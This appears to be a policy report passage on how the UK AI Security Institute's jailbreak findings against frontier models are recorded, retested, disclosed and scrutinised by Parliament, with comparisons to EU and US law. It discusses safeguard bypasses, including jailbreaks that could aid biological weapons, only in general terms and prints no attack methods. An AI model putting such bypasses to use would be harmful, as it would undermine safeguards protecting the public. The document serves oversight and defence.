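The record keeps the narrow and broad claims apart, so the developer can't use the 300 failures as evidence that every disguise has stopped working. It also includes both the developer's and the tester's severity grades, so readers can see when the two disagree, and over several years they could see whether one company always grades lower than its testers.

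The same record would be riskier for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons. Attackers would learn from "3 of 40 worked" that a short search was likely to succeed. For a severe weakness that is still open, the testing body could publish only the reference, the date, the product, the severity, the status and the next review, then add the rest after a successful retest. It might also have to delay naming the affected versions if an old one is still available somewhere, as the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol was in Codex after OpenAI had replaced it in ChatGPT. Otherwise attackers could use the record to find the unrepaired copy.

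If the same technique works on other companies' models, the testing body should tell those companies before it publishes anything, as CERT/CC does with shared software flaws. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of its full confidential report. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the method, but if the report later came out, anyone could use the hash to check that the report hadn't been changed.

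The testing body should write the record. The developer could have a week to point out errors and trade secrets and could add a comment, but it couldn't delete the result. A company would be more likely to accept these terms before testing began, when neither side knew what the testers would find. Publishing an unfixed vulnerability would then be routine and would look less like an attack on a particular company. Developers might still refuse because they fear lawsuits. The testing body would also have to avoid implying that "fixed" means "safe". In 2024 AISI said that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and an entry marked "fixed" would show only the result of a particular test on a particular date.

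What OpenAI published about GPT-5.5 could have filled most of an entry. The status would have been "changed, not verified", with the result left blank. OpenAI's card gives no date for another attempt, so readers still can't tell whether UK AISI went back to check.

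## What accountability to Parliament and the public would require

A member of Parliament can ask a minister whether UK AISI ever managed to check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Members have asked many questions about the institute's work, but mostly about which models it tests or whether testing should be compulsory. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered five written questions between October 2025 and April 2026 and took oral questions in the Commons in May. Another minister answered in the Lords in June. Neither minister said how many vulnerabilities had been found or fixed, or mentioned a retest.

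| Date | Subject of the question | Vulnerabilities found | Fixes claimed | Retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025, written | Compulsory testing before release | No figure | None | Not mentioned |
| 14 January 2026, written | Access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta | No figure | None | Not mentioned |
| 10 February, written | Whether the institute tested Grok before launch | No figure | Works with labs "to improve safeguards" | Not mentioned |
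| 27 March, written | Information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure | "A large number" | All of that "large number" | Not mentioned |
| 28 April, written | Independent assessment of dangerous systems | No figure | "Tangible changes" | Not mentioned |
| 20 May, Commons | Whether voluntary commitments are enough | No figure | None | Not mentioned |
| 16 June, Lords | National security, including the Fable 5 jailbreak | No figure | None | Not mentioned |

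### What the written answers mean

The answer of 27 March comes closest to an account of repairs. Narayan wrote that the institute's testing had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had "addressed prior to release". He was describing only the vulnerabilities that companies addressed, and they could have left just as many unaddressed. "Addressed", like OpenAI's "mitigated", also does not necessarily mean that the attacks stopped working.

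AISI has published rougher figures of its own. Its review of 2025 reported that biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", and that a red-teaming exercise on AI agents, run with the security company Grey Swan, found 62,000. The first figure is probably a count of distinct weaknesses and the second a count of successful attacks. A minister could truthfully give Parliament either one, so a member who asks for a number should also ask what was counted.

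On 28 April Narayan wrote that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment, "reducing the risk from day one". OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 five days earlier, after changing its safeguards in ways the institute couldn't verify. That case fits his claim about changes but doesn't support his claim about reduced risk, because the institute had no evidence that the changes worked in the final configuration. Narayan was describing the institute's work in general, so his answer wasn't false. But a member who read it that week could reasonably have believed that government testers had confirmed the latest repairs.

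Even the number of models tested is hard to use. Narayan gave it as "over 30" in October 2025 and again six months later, although the institute had tested more models in the meantime. The Ministerial Code requires ministers to give Parliament accurate information and to correct mistakes quickly. That gives officials a reason to use phrases such as "over 30" and "addressed", which stay true whatever happens next.

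### When the government names a model

The government usually cites confidentiality as its reason for saying little about the institute's testing. In January a member asked whether four other developers had given the institute early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026) records that in February he gave the same reason for not saying whether the institute had tested xAI's chatbot before launch.

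That refusal affected a later debate. On 20 May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's "pre-release analysis" had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to the Hansard extract on Westminster Brief. She spoke as if the institute had analysed Grok before release, which the government had declined to confirm three months earlier. Narayan didn't confirm it in May either, so members couldn't tell whether the institute had tested Grok. If it had, Parliament would want to know whether it found the weakness and whether xAI ignored the report. If it hadn't, the images are little evidence of how well its testing works.

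The government has named models on other occasions. The minister in the Lords said in June that the institute had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Narayan himself named Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October while the institute was still testing it, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Each disclosure showed that Britain had access to an important model. Confidentiality may well have stopped ministers from naming other models, but these examples show that confidentiality isn't a fixed rule.

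In 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused access before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The January answer instead protected companies that refuse as well as those that agree.

Ministers can produce useful figures about repairs to the government's own systems. In the October speech, Narayan said that two pilots had used AI to help find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities across government, and that the central monitoring service had cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* adds that internal hackathons found over 400 flaws in public-sector software, which staff then patched. The government can check these patches itself because it controls the computers. It would need OpenAI's help to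 produce similar figures for OpenAI's safeguards, but it could at least publish how many of its own reports were still open.

### A direct question about a fix

Members have asked about a particular repair at least once. On 16 June 2026, four days after the US government forced Fable 5 offline, a peer asked in the Lords exchange *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* whether ministers had checked with Anthropic that it was addressing the jailbreak and, if it wasn't, why not. The minister replied that the institute has "great relationships with frontier developers", gives them feedback and publishes its findings. She added that it wasn't for her to discuss American export controls. The House did not learn whether anyone in the British government had asked Anthropic about a repair.

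Another peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. Some of these bypasses, the peer said, could yield instructions for dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but neither accepted nor denied the rest. Anthropic has said only that testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before launch. Both claims could be true if the institute's bypasses worked on just a few kinds of request. Parliament would need to see the institute's findings, and what Anthropic did about each, to judge how serious the peer's claim was.

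Later attempts got no further. At Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute. According to LBC, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI poses risks to national security and added that it could also help keep people safe. In a July hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the chair Liam Byrne noted that the United States had delayed British access to advanced models and asked how Britain could reduce its dependence on the United States. Narayan mainly described the government's plans to secure and design computer chips.

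The best public description of what happens after the institute reports a vulnerability is in a newspaper article, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the paper that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us" and "actually strengthen their system with us". A member of Parliament could usefully ask what the companies report back, and how often his team attacks the repaired system before accepting it.

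Given the earlier refusals, a member of Parliament might ask how many vulnerabilities the institute reported to developers in each of the last two years, how many of them developers said they had fixed, how many of those fixes the institute retested, and in how many retests the reported attack still worked. The "running commentary" objection hardly applies to this question because it doesn't mention any company or model. The minister could reply that the institute doesn't keep such figures, which would also be useful for Parliament to know.

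### What Parliament can use

Written questions are quick and easy, and the answers go on the public record. But they reveal only what the government knows and is willing to say. Members can't put written questions to OpenAI, and a written question can't make a minister produce OpenAI test results that the minister has never seen.

Select committees can probe further, because they can send for "persons, papers and records", question a witness for an hour and return to an evasive answer. The institute's September letter to Byrne about Mythos 5.1 gave his committee some of the information that written questions had failed to obtain. In it, the director, Henry de Zoete, also confirmed that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A chair could ask for the number of retests in the same way.

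Parliamentary committees have limited power to get evidence from either officials or companies. Civil servants speak to committees on behalf of their ministers, so de Zoete couldn't freely describe a failed fix if the government wanted it kept quiet. A committee can summon people from a private company, but it can do little to punish a refusal and can't compel an executive who stays in California. Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before the Commons culture committee in 2018. The committee later obtained internal Facebook documents only because the founder of a company suing Facebook brought them to London on a business trip. Companies often appear willingly, though. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta during its AI inquiry.

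Committees can also take evidence in private and choose not to publish it, so a developer might show members how often attacks succeeded before and after a repair. If a researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with a developer describes an ignored jailbreak in evidence that a committee accepts, parliamentary privilege stops British courts from penalising them for it. An American court still might, which would worry a researcher who lives in the United States.

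Some findings are too dangerous to discuss in an ordinary parliamentary committee. The Intelligence and Security Committee handles secret material about MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. Its members are bound by the Official Secrets Act, and it can ask the agencies for classified documents, though a minister can refuse. The committee and the prime minister can agree to extend its remit to other government work on intelligence or security, so they could add the institute's vulnerability records without a new law. The prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from the committee's reports, so the public would see its conclusions and perhaps some of the figures.

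The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, would be well suited to counting how often reported vulnerabilities are retested and with what results. It has a legal right to documents that a department holds, and it can study whether public money achieves its purpose. Its auditors could take every vulnerability report the institute sent in a year and check each file for the developer's reply, the date of any retest and the result. They wouldn't need to understand the jailbreak, and they could publish the totals without revealing it. But the office can't question the merits of government policy, so it couldn't say that testing should be compulsory. It also has no general right to enter a company that merely cooperates with the institute. If a developer did all the retesting itself and told the institute only that the problem was solved, the auditors would have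 little more than that statement to examine.

### Powers to demand proof

A legislature that wants more than the records on file has to give someone power over the developer. Laws and agreements in Europe and the United States provide this power to different degrees, but most would be more likely to produce a document than a test.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of those compared here. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which require developers of the riskiest ones to carry out and document adversarial testing. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information, which would give it the developer's own account of a repair. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model through an API or other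 technical means. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could use Article 92 to order a proper retest, but it doesn't have to do so each time a developer announces a fix, and it needs grounds for an evaluation first. A developer might also argue that access to "the model" doesn't cover a classifier that runs beside it, which is where many repairs are made. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said the Act is suited to handling the risks of uncontrolled AI systems, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026).

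Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, but an audit can involve very different amounts of testing. In the case of the bookshop's assistant, one auditor might read the developer's file, find an entry for 300 failed attempts at the bedtime-story request, check that a manager signed it and write a clean report. Another might open the shop's website and ask for the bedtime story. Only the second would notice that the developer had tested an old version. Unless the audit's terms require the auditor to attack the live product, an auditor can satisfy the law by reporting on the developer's retesting without repeating it.

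The 2025 versions of two Californian bills dealt with who checks AI models. SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify models, and developers that chose certification would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The certifying organisation would largely have decided what to test. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Better auditors would make any later audit law more useful, but the bill wouldn't have required developers to submit to a retest.

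The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press, but Infostart notes that the companies did not make clear how they would carry it out. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes two bills in Congress that would go further. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security testing of the most advanced systems. The other bill would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.

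| Measure | Compels a report? | Compels a retest? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, at the Commission's request | The Commission may evaluate the model, but needn't do so after a fix |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, through audits from 2028 | Only if the audit includes attacks on the live system |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | For developers that choose certification | Left largely to the certifying organisation |
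| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | No | No |
| White House accord | No, voluntary | No |
| UK voluntary testing | No | No |

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still in progress, would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In October the government said it was considering changes to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and added that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims. In that case, a hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to tell the authorities, but the developer would not have to disclose the unrepaired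 jailbreak that made the attack possible.

### Voluntary cooperation or statutory powers

Narayan set out the government's case to MPs and peers in February. He argued that existing laws on privacy, equality and data protection already apply to AI, and that fixed rules may not suit a technology that changes so quickly (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). When Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval before sale and AI systems don't, he replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". He thought it "an appropriate starting position" to have regulators enforce the law after release and an institute work with developers before it.

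Cooperation has given the institute a great deal of access. It was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the original Mythos for safety testing, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI also gave it grey-box access and let it attack unfinished safeguards. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but could not easily make its engineers discuss unfinished safeguards with the people attacking them. A company facing penalties might send lawyers to those meetings and disclose only the legal minimum. The government's argument is a good one for the slow work of improving a safeguard over several rounds.

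It is weaker where the tester and the developer disagree, or where a third party interferes. In September Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House then reportedly asked for other models to be withheld. Even good relationships couldn't guarantee the institute access that a third party could interrupt.

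Two parliamentary committees have concluded that Britain needs legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including no legal power to obtain models, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to halt deployment. The government by convention replies to such a report within two months. Narayan has said that ministers "will legislate wherever necessary", without committing them to a power over developers.

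Some of the pressure comes from people the voluntary system was built around. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in November that include audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Four hundred scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for a body to register and publish serious safety incidents. Infostart reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he thinks recent incidents mostly reflect engineering mistakes. That disagreement is about existential risk, and an engineering mistake in a safeguard still needs a retest.

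On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other select committees, that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks. Downing Street's account of the session describes this as one of four guardrails for an international agreement in 2027. For now, however, the government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help.

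British law would also have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling an AI product in Britain, which would matter to a company with many British customers. That condition wouldn't have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to anyone outside the United States. A law tied to sale would work best for products already on the British market, and retesting those products matters most to the British public.

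Another argument is that it is too early to regulate testing. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy of the American testing framework partly by arguing that there isn't much of a method to reveal yet, and compares AI with aircraft in the 1920s. That is a fair objection to a law for certifying models as safe. A law about repairs would require much less, because the tester already has an attack that worked and needs the right to try it again.

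### The minimum requirements

Parliament may want to know how many of the vulnerabilities the institute reported last year still work on the products people are using. To answer that, someone must be able to reach those products, attack them again, record the results and publish a summary. Someone outside the institute must also be able to confirm that the summary matches the record. Parliament could get this answer without some of the wider proposals, such as a power to block releases.

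The first requirement is access to the deployed version. A pre-release copy isn't enough, as the configuration issue with GPT-5.5 showed. This access is easier to grant than early access, because the institute can open an account like any customer. A foreign government that wants to see an unreleased model first has less reason to object when a British tester uses one already on sale. The institute needs protection from account bans and from legal action under the developer's terms of use, and a record of the configuration it reached. The developer's main burden would be the engineering time spent keeping that record. The main objection is security, since an account with permission to attack the system would be valuable to a criminal who stole it. The institute could reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts, with no special privileges, that the developer restores after a ban.

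Access is of little use if the developer can decide when testing stops. The second requirement is therefore a right to retest any vulnerability the institute has reported, both when the developer announces a fix and after later changes to the system. Retesting would mainly require staff time. If the institute reported 36 vulnerabilities in a year and spent 18 hours looking for a new way in after each repair, the searches would take 648 hours, or about four months of one expert's work. Repeating every search monthly for a year would take more than four experts working full time. The institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, so it could manage one search per repair, but monthly searches would take staff away from testing new models. After minor updates, it could save time by using software to repeat only the reported attacks.

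Developers will object that retests delay releases. The law could grant a right to retest without delaying releases by letting products launch during the test, but the public would carry the risk in the meantime. For a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon, a delay of a few days may be justified. Parliament would have to decide which vulnerabilities justify a delay, or give that decision to a regulator.

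Third, testers and developers both need a duty to record the status of each vulnerability. An entry like the public record proposed earlier would be enough for most purposes, with a confidential annex for the method and the developer's account of what it changed. Of the five requirements, this would add the least work, because they already need much of the information to do their jobs.

The strongest objection to a duty to keep honest records is that developers fear lawsuits. Under a voluntary system, that fear discourages honest records because a careful company creates evidence against itself that a careless one avoids creating. A duty that applied to every developer would remove the careless company's advantage. Parliament could also limit the use of the records in lawsuits, but victims of a real attack would then find it harder to prove that the developer knew about the vulnerability.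 The duty would be worth having even without that limit.

The fourth requirement is that neither the developer nor a minister can stop the institute from reporting that a fix failed. The American centre shows what can happen without that protection. The Associated Press reported in November that Congress had been asking since August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its evaluations, and that critics feared its findings could be "altered or muted" to suit the industry. Others told the AP that working more closely with the White House might bring the centre attention and money.

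Britain has a milder version of the problem. In late November the institute wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter was frank, but it is public because the prime minister asked for it to be, and its official page lists his own office as the publisher (AI Security Institute, 2026). A prime minister who disliked the message might not have published it.

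The institute could publish its figures on repairs twice a year, under the rules that already apply to official statistics. Statisticians announce their publication dates in advance, and a minister who dislikes the unemployment figures can't hold them back. One objection is that ministers would lose control over awkward news, perhaps during trade talks with Washington. A more serious one is that developers may stop volunteering access to a body that can embarrass them. Publication rules would therefore work better alongside a legal right of access than on their own.

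De Mooy suggests how to keep the dangerous details out of public reports. The government has long published export-control thresholds, such as the strength of encryption that requires a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The institute could likewise publish its definition of a successful retest and the number of products that passed, but keep the attacks secret.

The last requirement is a body that can inspect the confidential record. If the institute publishes only totals, it could describe a narrow retest as a thorough one, or quietly stop retesting the companies it most wants to please. With dozens of reports a year, an inspector could read every file. The National Audit Office could check that the counts were right. The Intelligence and Security Committee could examine the most sensitive cases, if the prime minister agreed to widen its remit and it hired people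 who understand AI models. Both could check the evidence behind each claim without repeating the attacks: which version the testers attacked, how many times they tried, and who decided that the answers were harmless.

Having independent inspectors check the institute's files would cost a few specialist salaries and some secure storage. Developers and security officials would object that each new reader makes a leak more likely, and that a leaked file of working jailbreaks could do harm. To reduce that risk, the inspectors could work on the institute's premises and see the jailbreak method only when the rest of the file left them in doubt. The public would still have to trust the inspectors' account of the files, but the inspectors would have had no part in the developer's repair or the institute's test.
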